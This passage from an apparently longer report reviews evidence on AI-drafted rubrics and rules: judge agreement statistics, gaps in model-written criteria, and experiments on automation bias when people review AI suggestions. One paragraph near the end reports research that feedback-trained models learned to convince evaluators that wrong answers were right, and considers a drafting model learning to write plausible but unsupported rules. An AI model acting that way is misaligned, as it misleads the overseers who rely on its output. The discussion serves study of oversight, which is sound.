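To find out whether the edits mattered, Shi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 115 fixes twice, once with the unedited draft rubrics and once with the edited ones. Three of the paper's authors had already labeled the same fixes and settled their disagreements by discussion, finding 44 valid and 71 invalid. In the table below, kappa measures the judge's agreement with these consensus labels, recall is the share of valid fixes that the judge accepted, and precision is the share of accepted fixes that were valid.

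| | Unedited drafts | Edited rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Recall | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.65 |

These rates imply that the judge rejected 15 of the 44 valid fixes with the unedited drafts but only 3 with the edited rubrics, so removing needless demands helped a great deal. However, the number of invalid fixes it accepted rose from about 19 to 22. Precision rose only because the judge also accepted more valid fixes. Shi and colleagues credit the edits with correcting errors that had led the judge to accept invalid fixes. That may have happened for some bugs, but the judge accepted no fewer invalid fixes overall.

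The comparison also favors the edited rubrics, because the three people used them, not the drafts, to label the fixes. Using the same text as the people would probably have raised the judge's kappa somewhat even if the edits had made the rubrics no better.

### Why there were so few additions

Shi and colleagues conclude from the edits that the model tends to write too much, not too little, which would mean that the drafts were nearly complete and the reviewers had little to add. There are good reasons to believe this. The model had access to a correct fix, and the reviewers were experienced engineers whose task included making sure that each rubric captured everything a fix needed.

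Alternatively, the reviewers may have missed gaps in the rubrics, and the later stages of the study suggest that there were some. Before their discussions, the three people who labeled the fixes disagreed about 34 of them. In 9 cases they disagreed about whether to accept a fix that changed more than the bug required. In 8 others the rubric was unclear, incomplete, conflicting or open to different interpretations. Similarly, of the judge's 25 mistakes with the edited rubrics, 9 concerned unnecessary changes and 6 concerned ambiguous rubrics.

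Reviewers had deleted demands they considered superfluous, including "Changes must be minimal", but the people who applied the rubrics turned out to need some version of that requirement. Shi and colleagues now propose a universal rule that a fix with unnecessary changes is invalid. The gap was hard to see from reading the rubrics because it appeared only when people applied them to a fix that did too much.

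Some added content also remained after the review. Shi and colleagues mention fixes that the judge rejected as failing to compile, although they had passed the tests. The rubric required the developer to update a particular file and add its dependencies, but the fixes never used that file.

None of this shows that the rubrics had many gaps. The most common reason for disagreement, in 15 of the 34 cases, was that someone overlooked a requirement that was in the rubric. But the study did not count missing requirements, and its design would make that hard to do. Six of the paper's authors did the reviewing and three did the labeling. They had designed the method themselves, and no outsider searched the finished rubrics for omissions.

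### Drafting without a correct answer

When a principle is about values, there is no known fix to give the drafting model. The health panel left only a sentence and four commitments for a reviewer to check the draft against. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation in *RubricBench*. They had models write rubrics from a user's request alone and compared them with rubrics that people had written from the same requests.

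Across five methods of generating rubrics, the rubrics covered only 26% to 54% of the criteria that people had written, and 54% to 76% of the generated items matched none of those criteria. The method that covered the most started from general criteria that people had supplied.

In one case a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to notice this and ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks whether the arithmetic is right for whatever rate the response assumes. A judge using the model's rubric preferred a response that made up a 3% rate to one that asked the user. A reviewer who read only that rubric would find its check on the arithmetic sensible, and might not think to require that the response ask for the rate.

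The 54% to 76% figure probably overstates how much of the generated material was bad. Two people wrote each human rubric independently, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on and removed anything inessential. A model's criterion could be reasonable and still match nothing on such a short list. The low coverage is harder to explain this way, because the models missed criteria that both writers had considered essential. Newer models may do better, but Zhang and colleagues found that sampling more rubrics or refining them repeatedly hardly helped the models they tested.

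The *RubricBench* results on additions also agree with the Google study's. Zhang and colleagues rated individual criteria for strictness and necessity, and 13.7% of the models' criteria were strict but unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of those written by people.

The way reviewers work also affects whether they find omissions. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes rubrics refined through experts' inline comments. The refined rubrics mainly improved by covering more of the reference criteria, though they lost some precision in some fields, and the overall match improved in four of six fields. This is nearly the reverse of the Google record, where reviewers mostly deleted. A likely reason is that experts commenting on a piece of work mention what matters to them in it, whether or not the rubric covers it, while someone editing a list starts from what is already there.

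Some review procedures don't let reviewers add criteria. In the one that *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) describes, a model flags doubtful criteria and an expert decides whether to keep, modify, split, merge or delete each one. An independent reviewer then runs the flagging again, and the rubric usually settles after two or three rounds. This is a reasonable way to clarify the criteria, which experts wrote themselves. But if the list left out one of a panel's commitments, that commitment would still be missing after three rounds, because the model can only flag criteria already on the list.

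Google's model had an answer to copy from. Rules about values that are drafted without one are more likely to have gaps. If reviewers of those drafts also made many deletions and almost no additions, that would suggest they were missing the gaps, not that the drafts were complete.

### Correcting agreement for chance

When there is no answer to check against, developers often ask several people to review the same thing and see how far they agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, and it can be very misleading. Suppose two reviewers each read 100 sub-rules and decide whether to accept them as faithful:

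| | Reviewer B accepts | Reviewer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A accepts | 85 | 5 |
| Reviewer A rejects | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds excellent. But each of them accepts 90 sub-rules. If they had accepted sub-rules at random at that rate, without reading them, both would have accepted about 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both would have rejected about 1 (0.1 × 0.1). So they would have agreed on about 82 anyway. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

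kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

If the two reviewers had instead both accepted 45 sub-rules, both rejected 45 and disagreed on 10, they would still agree on 90%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

Kappa therefore tends to be low when nearly everything passes, so a low value doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless. It does draw attention to the rejected items, which matter most. In the table above, 15 sub-rules were rejected by at least one reviewer, and the reviewers agreed on only 5 of these. If the review is meant to catch unfaithful rules, that is much worse than 90% agreement suggests.

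A gap between raw agreement and kappa is common in real data. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three models classify medical grading criteria as factual, procedural or normative. The models agreed 80% of the time, but they would have agreed 65% of the time by chance, so kappa was only about 0.43.

### One rubric or several

Before they had a model draft anything, Shi and colleagues tested how much people agree about bug fixes when each works alone. Three of them wrote their own rubrics for five bugs and then judged 52 fixes, with a kappa of 0.31. They disagreed about the cause of a bug, whether unnecessary changes were acceptable, and what a fix had to do besides work.

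Each rater then judged the same fixes again with a colleague's rubric. A rater's two sets of judgments agreed at a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49, while two raters using the same rubric agreed at 0.53 to 0.84. So the choice of rubric affected the verdicts more than the choice of rater did.

The three then studied their disagreements, designed the template and wrote refined rubrics. Three new raters who used these rubrics on the same 52 fixes reached a kappa of 0.66. Part of this improvement may be specific to those fixes, because the three had already seen where raters disagreed on them when they wrote the refined rubrics. But agreement was nearly as good in the later test on 48 bugs, which used rubrics that the model drafted and reviewers edited. The three raters in that test were unanimous on 70% of the 115 fixes, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.60.

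This is strong evidence that people grade more consistently with a shared rubric, but no evidence that the rubric is right, since raters would also converge on a bad one. In the health example, two raters could agree almost perfectly on the added rule, "Recommend a doctor in every answer", because anyone can see whether an answer mentions a doctor. They would probably agree less about "Present the options without urging one", which the panel endorsed. A developer who kept the lines with the highest kappa would keep the added rule and might drop the endorsed one.

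### Detailed definitions that models follow and people don't

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, went much further with shared rules. They work at Cisco on systems that detect harmful conversations. They replaced the usual one- or two-sentence definition of a category such as harassment with a document they call a constitution. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long and lists required elements, exclusions, borderline rulings and worked examples. An AI model writes and revises the text, and a person decides which changes to accept.

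Models disagreed far less often when given the longer text. The largest improvement in the study, a factor of 57, came when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini looked for harassing intent in ordinary chatbot conversations. They disagreed on 22.9 conversations in 1,000 with a paragraph-long definition and on 0.4 with the full document.

Berlin and Swanda also gave the full documents to human annotators, who labeled 392 test prompts from a safety benchmark called HarmBench. Here is how often a group of three raters failed to be unanimous:

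| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The large gap on non-violent crime may come mostly from how annotators treated piracy. Piracy is a non-violent crime under the document, but three of the four annotators didn't flag a prompt about how to download a copyrighted film for free. There were about 100 similar cases. Berlin and Swanda conclude that the annotators replaced the written rule with their own intuition that piracy isn't really a crime.

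That description is fair if the document is the authority, as it is for a company that wants consistent labels. But if a panel had endorsed only "do not help with non-violent crime" and an AI had expanded it into the document, the three annotators might be showing what ordinary people mean by the phrase, and the ruling on piracy might go beyond what the panel endorsed. We can't tell from their labels, because no one asked them whether the ruling belonged in the document.

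The early harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures, which seems a sensible way to protect free debate. But it missed 26 HarmBench prompts that people had labeled as harassment, 17 of which were requests to invent defamatory material about named politicians. All four annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Berlin and Swanda did change the document in this case, but the revised version still missed 48% of what people had labeled as harassment. Models can therefore agree almost unanimously on how to apply a definition that leaves out about half of the cases people would include.

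Annotators exposed some gaps only by departing from the text. One prompt asked for an article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated. The hate speech document covered the glorification of hate but had no ruling on genocide denial. One of the four annotators flagged the prompt, and Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that the gap was real. If all four had followed the document strictly, their labels would have agreed and the gap would have stayed hidden.

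They also report that their own paragraph-long definition, derived from the full document, produced substantially different labels from the full document on harassment and non-violent crime. The paragraph didn't contain enough information to reproduce the full document's rulings. People who endorsed only the paragraph would therefore have endorsed few of those rulings, however consistently models applied them.

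### When a model expands a criterion

Longer rules don't always produce more agreement. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write and review all 2,593 criteria in *ResearchRubrics*, which are for grading long research reports. They didn't start from a model's drafts because reviewers may anchor on what a draft already contains.

They then tested the effect of having a model add qualifiers and examples to these criteria. A model judge graded reports by three research systems, once with the original criteria and once with the expanded ones, and they compared its verdicts with people's. They measured agreement with macro F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for "met" and one for "not met", then averages the two. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if both verdicts were equally common.

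With the original criteria, the judge scored between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the research system. With the expanded criteria it scored between 0.51 and 0.56, so the expansion removed most of its advantage over chance. Adding short examples, such as the name of a relevant policy, to the original criteria raised the score by one to three points.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the expansion caused "semantic drift" and misplaced emphasis. If so, this is direct evidence of unfaithful drafting. The human labels presumably rest on the original criteria, so a judge that faithfully applied an altered criterion would disagree with them. But the criteria may have kept their meaning, and the judge may have struggled with the longer text. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare the expanded criteria with the originals, or have people grade with the expanded ones.

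The result seems to conflict with Berlin and Swanda's, where a 300-line document helped, but the two projects added different kinds of text. At Cisco, each ruling settled a case on which models had disagreed, and a person approved it. In *ResearchRubrics*, the model elaborated criteria that were already working, and no one decided which questions the extra words should settle. So whether added text helps probably depends on whether it resolves a real uncertainty, not on its length.

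### Physicians who split over the same answer

Expert reviewers often disagree about a particular answer even when they have a clear criterion. HealthBench, a large test of how well language models answer medical questions, includes physicians' judgments on whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians using 34 criteria. In 22.5% of cases, the physicians who graded the same answer by the same criterion did not all agree.

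The criteria were met 77% of the time, so two physicians who gave that verdict at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. They actually agreed on about 77.5%, a kappa of roughly 0.37. A health rubric can therefore match one physician's grading but not another's.

Rewriting the criteria would probably not reduce disagreement among physicians much. Which criterion a case involved explained 15.8% of the variation in whether physicians marked it as met, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Criteria with more evaluative wording had slightly more disagreement, but wording and text length together explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

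Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variation in verdicts to noise in physicians' judgment of particular cases. This overstates the noise because their calculation has no term for the answer itself, so the 81.8% also includes variation that arises because some answers meet a criterion and others don't. The 22.5% is safer to rely on because it is a direct measure of disagreement.

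Developers can act on one cause of the disagreement, which is missing information or an ambiguous question. A separate group of physicians tagged the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Graders split in 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the question was ambiguous, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even with complete scenarios.

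By analogy, reviewers might agree more about whether a sub-rule is faithful if they saw the panel's recorded reasons as well as its sentence. That seems likely to me, but these data can't confirm it, because the physicians graded answers and didn't compare criteria with a source.

### Agreeing that a rule is faithful

Nearly all the agreement figures above come from reviewers applying rules to answers. Checking whether a rule is faithful to its source is a different task, and reviewers who agree well on one may not agree well on the other.

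*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a set of finance and law questions with 19,356 grading criteria, written by experts rather than language models. An independent expert then marked each criterion as agree or disagree, and agreed with 93.9% of them. When two experts used the criteria to grade answers, their kappa was only 0.589.

The 93.9% agreement doesn't show that experts agree more easily on what the rules should be than on how to apply them. It isn't corrected for chance, and kappa can't correct it here. Whoever wrote the criteria had in effect accepted all of them, and when one reviewer accepts everything, chance agreement equals observed agreement and kappa is zero, however careful the other reviewer was. Having two outside experts each mark the criteria would give a usable figure. The expert also had no endorsed principle to compare the criteria with, and was judging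 whether each one was clear and valid for the question. A reviewer who can only agree or disagree with the listed criteria also can't report a missing one.

| Study | What the raters judged | Agreement | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, own rubrics | Whether a bug fix is valid | Kappa 0.31 | Judgment without a shared rule |
| Shi and colleagues, refined rubrics | Whether a bug fix meets the rubric | Kappa 0.66 | Application |
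| Berlin and Swanda | Whether a prompt falls under a definition | Three people unanimous on 70% to 98% | Application |
| Sharma and colleagues | Whether a report meets a criterion | Macro F1 0.72 to 0.76 between judge and people | Application |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a medical answer meets a criterion | 77.5% raw, kappa roughly 0.37 | Application |
| Akyürek and colleagues, grading | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Kappa 0.589 | Application |
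| Akyürek and colleagues, validation | Whether a criterion is valid | 93.9% raw | Validity, without a source |

Two projects described earlier provide the closest evidence on fidelity. When the PolicyPad researchers judged whether existing documents contained a rule, their agreement had a kappa of 0.41. The annotators in He and colleagues' study judged fidelity directly and mostly agreed, but they accepted as faithful two rewrites of the torture rule that require different things.

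## Experiments on whether people catch errors in AI drafts

The annotators who approved two conflicting versions of the torture rule could see the original wording. They may have found the judgment hard, or they may have been too willing to approve an existing text. We can't distinguish between these explanations from records of real reviews, because nobody knows for certain which drafts were wrong. In an experiment, a researcher can plant errors in the drafts, or give some people no draft, and compare the results.

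Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors who use decision software. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them. In the health example, approving "Recommend a doctor in every answer" would be an error of commission, and overlooking the missing commitment about risky choices would be an error of omission.

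*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists conditions that make the bias more likely: a heavy workload, a complex task, little time, and trust in the system. All of these apply to someone who has to read two hundred example answers before a deadline, when the model that wrote them usually writes well.

### Checking an AI's answer against a table

In the largest experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures, a dull task with right answers. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and the participant decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, modeling the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work.

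Each person checked ten tables. The researchers randomly varied three things:

- Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. The others only had to reject it.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could win a small bonus by ranking among the most accurate 10%.

The results come from the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

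People who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures, and Beck and colleagues conclude that the extra work discouraged them from correcting the AI. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy was similar, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

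Whether the requirement does harm therefore depends on which mistake is worse. In a fidelity review, it may be worse to reject a good sub-rule, since dropped content is harder to notice than added content.

Neither accuracy rate is impressive, because someone who rejected every figure without looking would have been right on four of the seven tables, or 57%. The bonus didn't help, and Beck and colleagues suspect that people were already trying their best. Participants spent about 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong.

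The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions count. There were only ten tables, so each kind of error had very few examples, and the exact percentages could change a lot with different ones. But the gap is large, and a sub-rule that goes beyond its source, such as "Recommend a doctor in every answer", is more like the third kind, because it contains no slip that a careful reader could spot from the wording.

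The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors people missed because of the AI. Someone who didn't understand the emissions rules might have picked the same wrong figure without a suggestion.

### Skeptical reviewers

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about their attitudes toward AI and automation. Those with less favorable views accepted fewer wrong figures but rejected more correct ones, and they were more accurate overall. These attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

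The researchers didn't assign the attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the participants took the survey. Skeptical people may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as how carefully they read. So the result doesn't show that a developer could improve a review by making reviewers more suspicious.

Still, Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers tend to view AI favorably, and so may miss errors when they check their own systems. A developer's staff are in this position when they approve rules that the developer's own model drafted. The participants who skipped the survey are probably more like the people a developer would hire online, and they performed about as well as those who liked AI.

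### Physicians and planted errors

Experts should do better, and to some extent they do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms along with a category that they believed a new AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Here is how often the radiologists chose the right category:

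| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still followed it or made some other mistake more than half the time. The gap between the columns somewhat exaggerates the harm from wrong advice, because correct suggestions presumably helped. A radiologist working alone would probably score between the two.

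The task in a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) is much closer to reviewing a draft. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. The medical information service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the participants failed to deal with the errors adequately. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

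These figures are consistent. If each physician missed each error 70% of the time, independently, the chance of catching all four would be 0.3⁴, or under 1%, so we should expect almost everyone to miss at least one. A developer would gain from having several reviewers only if they tended to catch different errors.

Much like people who review sub-rules, the physicians read fluent text that was mostly fine, changed what they thought needed changing and put their names to the rest. But the sample was small and came from one hospital system, and the study didn't include physicians who wrote their own replies, who would also have made mistakes. The physicians were also looking for medical errors, which they are trained to recognize. A physician who reviews the health panel's rules might find nothing medically wrong with a rule that recommends seeing a doctor every time.

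### Asking reviewers for a reason

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested whether people judge suggestions better when they have to explain their decisions. Students in a data science course at a US university had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for a data analysis. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then offered each student eight suggestions for revising it. The researchers instructed the model to make four of them sound and four flawed. The flawed ones were:

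- a theory that the model had invented or misapplied, with fictitious references;
- a data source that had nothing to do with the proposal;
- an illogical interpretation of possible results;
- a structure that doesn't suit a proposal.

In one group, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. In another, 64 students did the same and also wrote a brief reason for each decision. Students who didn't have to give reasons accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, and those who did accepted 41%, which is about one fewer per student out of four. Both groups accepted most of the sound suggestions (81% without reasons and 86% with them, a difference that could easily be chance). So having to give reasons seems to have helped students tell flawed suggestions from sound ones, rather than just making them more likely to reject any suggestion.

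A third group of 62 students used an interface like that of commercial writing assistants, which let them accept all, some or none of the suggestions. In this group, 32% accepted all eight, flaws included. In the group that had to decide on each suggestion separately, 31% did, so the extra clicks alone made almost no difference. Among the students who wrote reasons, 16% accepted all eight, though the difference from the group with separate decisions could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

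The students were judging changes to something they had written minutes earlier, and they knew what they wanted it to say. A panel member who reviews an expansion of her own principle is in a similar position. Two of the flaws, the irrelevant data source and the unsuitable structure, were also problems of fit, like a sub-rule that is sensible in general but has no basis in the panel's commitments. Students who wrote reasons accepted fewer of these two flaws as well.

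The students' reasons were often poor. Many accepted a flawed suggestion with a few words, such as "it's reasonable". Others appealed to a general principle, for example that extra evidence is always nice to have. A reviewer could similarly approve the health assistant's doctor rule by writing that seeing a doctor is always sensible, which is true but wouldn't show whether the panel wanted the rule. Asking the reviewer which commitment supports the rule would probably work better, because no commitment supports the doctor rule. Tao and colleagues didn't test a requirement this specific.

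Students also rejected bad suggestions for the wrong reasons. Of the students who turned down the invented theory, 24 objected that it contradicted their proposal or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of those gave no other reason. Only 14 students questioned whether it was true. If the invented theory had supported their argument, more of them might have accepted it. Likewise, a reviewer who deletes an added sub-rule because she dislikes it might keep another that she likes.

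Part of the effect may not come from reasoning, since writing an explanation takes time and being asked for one can hint that something is wrong. Tao and colleagues argue that a mere hint would have made students suspicious of the sound suggestions too, which didn't happen. This is a fair answer about hints, but the study can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of the extra time. The students also came from a single course, the work was ungraded, and half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a student would normally see.

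### When there is no answer key

In the studies above, researchers could call a suggestion wrong because they had an answer to compare it with. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used a task in which several answers are plausible. In the main part of the study, online workers labeled 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccine decisions in New York City with any of 20 themes that applied, such as "Getting back to normal" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

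Some of the workers saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested, and others worked alone. Here is how many of GPT-4's labels people also chose:

| People who chose the label | Working alone | After seeing GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All five | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting the suggestions. Of every 100 labels GPT-4 proposed, a majority of people would have come up with 40 on their own, and at least 40 more gained a majority only when people had seen them. Llama 3.1's suggestions had a smaller but still large effect, and 65% of its labels had the support of at least three of five people.

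GPT-4's suggestions changed the conclusions a reader might draw about New Yorkers. People found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 excerpts when they worked alone and in 19 when they saw GPT-4's labels. A health official might decide to publish more statistics after reading the second set of labels, but probably wouldn't after reading the first.

The extra labels aren't necessarily mistakes, since GPT-4 may have noticed themes that people overlooked. People who saw suggestions also failed simple checks of understanding no more often than the others. But people would also choose more of GPT-4's labels if they were deferring to it, and without an answer key we can't tell how much each explanation contributed.

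Once people have seen a model's suggestions, their approval no longer gives independent evidence about its work. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against the majority's on a scale from 0 to 1. The same labels scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. A developer would make a similar mistake by reporting reviewers' approval rate for model-drafted sub-rules as a measure of the model's fidelity.

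Agreement between reviewers also becomes less informative. All five people gave the same answer much more often after seeing the same suggestions, and kappa would not remove this effect because it corrects for chance agreement, not for a shared influence. Reviewers' confidence is not a good guide either. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions for the New York excerpts reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community. They didn't work any faster, although they had to answer an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

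### Fluent drafts and lighter editing

People may accept a draft more readily when it reads well. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people with a background in computer science to each edit three abstracts for an imaginary conference. Some abstracts came from published papers, and GPT-4o wrote the others from excerpts of the same papers. Editors could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted a randomly chosen one of their three abstracts. Only some editors learned who or what had written the text.

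| Author of the abstract | Did editors know? | Average characters changed | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| A person | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

Editors who didn't know the source changed GPT-4o's abstracts less than human-written ones. They also rated GPT-4o's abstracts as more readable, and they edited less when they found a text readable. The lighter editing could be automation bias, but it is also the right response to a good draft. The abstracts contained no planted errors, so we can't tell whether the editors overlooked anything.

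Editors changed an average of 310 characters in each human-written abstract, even though these abstracts had already appeared at leading conferences. Some of the changes probably came from the editors' taste, or from a feeling that they ought to change something because they were paid to edit. The number of edits is therefore weak evidence of how carefully someone reviewed a draft.

*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the worry that generative AI could make automation bias more common, because fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than the content deserves. It adds that the studies it identified hadn't tested this directly. Hazra and colleagues' result is consistent with the worry but doesn't establish it.

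Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained with human feedback had become better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right. Such training rewards answers that people approve of, so a model can learn to look right as well as to be right. The models of 2024 are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens now. But the incentive remains, and it could apply to drafting rules. If developers train a drafting model on reviewers' approval, it may learn to write sub-rules that sound responsible, whether or not the source supports them.

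### When people reject good AI text

People also reject correct AI output. In one of the tables that Beck and colleagues used, from the phone company BlackBerry, the AI's figure was right, but participants could only see this if they knew the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% accepted the figure. The others seem to have been confused rather than deferential to the AI, and confusion can make people reject a good suggestion as easily as accept a bad one.

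Other studies have found a more general distrust. Hazra and colleagues cite experiments by Fiedler and Döpke, in which evaluators preferred texts labeled as human-written to identical texts labeled as AI-generated, even when the labels were false. Beck and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), which found that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms humans. Beck and colleagues' own experiment didn't reproduce this effect. Participants who saw three wrong figures at the start were not meaningfully more suspicious than those who saw three right ones.

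Editors with doctorates were an exception to the pattern in Hazra and colleagues' study and changed GPT-4o's abstracts more than the human ones. They didn't know the source of each abstract, so they can't have been reacting to the label. They may have recognized the model's habits, or noticed weaknesses that less experienced editors missed. We can't judge from the acceptance figures whether their extra edits were worthwhile.

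A panel that distrusts AI drafting might delete rules that express exactly what it meant. A developer who chose only skeptical reviewers would probably catch more content that the model added, but also lose more good rules. Beck and colleagues recommend a diverse group of annotators, which seems safer. Requiring reviewers to give a reason for deleting a rule, as well as for keeping one, would also help.

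### Comparing the remedies

Written reasons have the best support of the remedies in these experiments. They reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions but not of sound ones, although students who wrote reasons still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions. Separate decisions had no effect on their own, but they are still worth having because reviewers can't give a reason for each sub-rule if they approve the whole draft with one click.

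Requiring a correction is riskier because it gave Beck and colleagues' participants an incentive to say that everything was fine. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group rejects. In a fidelity review, the person who flags a sub-rule then wouldn't have to rewrite it. They didn't test this arrangement, and it would cost more. Whoever rewrites the sub-rule would also need to know why the first reviewer objected.

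**Forming one's own answer first.** Tao and colleagues report that Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found people use AI suggestions more critically when the suggestions arrive after a delay or only on request. The vaccine study shows why this might help, because people who worked alone produced very different labels. But those people never saw GPT-4's suggestions, and someone who labels an excerpt first might still switch after seeing GPT-4's choice.

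In a fidelity review, the equivalent would be to list the panel's commitments before opening the draft, which also helps catch omissions. Written reasons can't reveal omissions, because a reviewer can only give reasons for the sub-rules in the draft.

Telling people that a draft came from AI seems to make little difference to how they treat it. In the vaccine study, one group saw a list headed "Suggested tags", and another saw the same list with a note that the tags came from AI. The two groups found the suggestions about equally helpful, and both adopted most of them. In Hazra and colleagues' study, telling editors that an abstract came from AI didn't significantly change how much they edited it. Acceptance was somewhat higher when they knew (77.3%, compared with 70.6%), though this could be chance. People seem to be influenced by having a draft in front of them, whoever they think wrote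 it, so a developer has little to gain by concealing that a model drafted the rules.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that displaying the model's confidence, or several alternative suggestions, might weaken its influence, but they didn't test either. A general warning isn't enough. Students in Tao and colleagues' study saw a notice that AI content can include mistakes, but those who only had to accept or reject suggestions still accepted 65% of the flawed ones. A warning about a particular sub-rule would be more useful if the model could identify which ones lacked support. But it might well be confident about the doctor rule, because that rule is excellent advice by most standards.

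Showing reviewers alternatives seems more promising for rules about values. A reviewer who saw only "do not mention the treatment again" or only "check once that the person knows the consequences" might take that rule for the obvious reading of the panel's words. If she saw both, she would realize that the words leave a choice open.

### Which results carry over to rules

Judging fidelity is partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of interpretation. Whether the panel's notes mention doctors is a fact that a reviewer can look up, much as participants looked up emissions in a table. Whether "most people start with the spray" presses a choice on someone is a judgment, more like deciding whether a comment expresses mistrust. This affects how much each study can tell us about reviewing sub-rules:

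| Study | What resembles reviewing sub-rules | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | People check a claim against a source beside it | The source gives one right answer, and no suggestion leaves anything out |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Experts make a difficult judgment | They read images, with no text to compare |
| Biro and colleagues | Experts edit and approve fluent drafts | They look for mistakes of medicine |
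| Tao and colleagues | People judge additions to something of their own | Half of the suggestions are deliberately bad |
| Schroeder and colleagues | People interpret words that allow several readings | They label comments and don't approve rules |
| Hazra and colleagues | People revise a draft with its source material beside it | Success means pleasing reviewers |

The influence of the first suggestion is the result most likely to carry over to drafted rules and examples, because Schroeder and colleagues found it in a task without a right answer. It could be stronger for rules, where an unsure reviewer has no definite answer to compare with the draft. The benefit of written reasons probably carries over in part, since it held for poor fit as well as factual errors. The error rates shouldn't carry over, because they depend on how hard the planted errors were to catch, and the real drafts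 in these studies came from GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are well behind the models of October 2026. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot.

These experiments also provide much more evidence about errors of commission than about errors of omission. In the emissions and writing studies, every error appeared on the screen, where a careful person could reject it, and nobody had to notice that a suggestion was missing. The results may therefore overestimate how well people would do when they also have to find dropped content.

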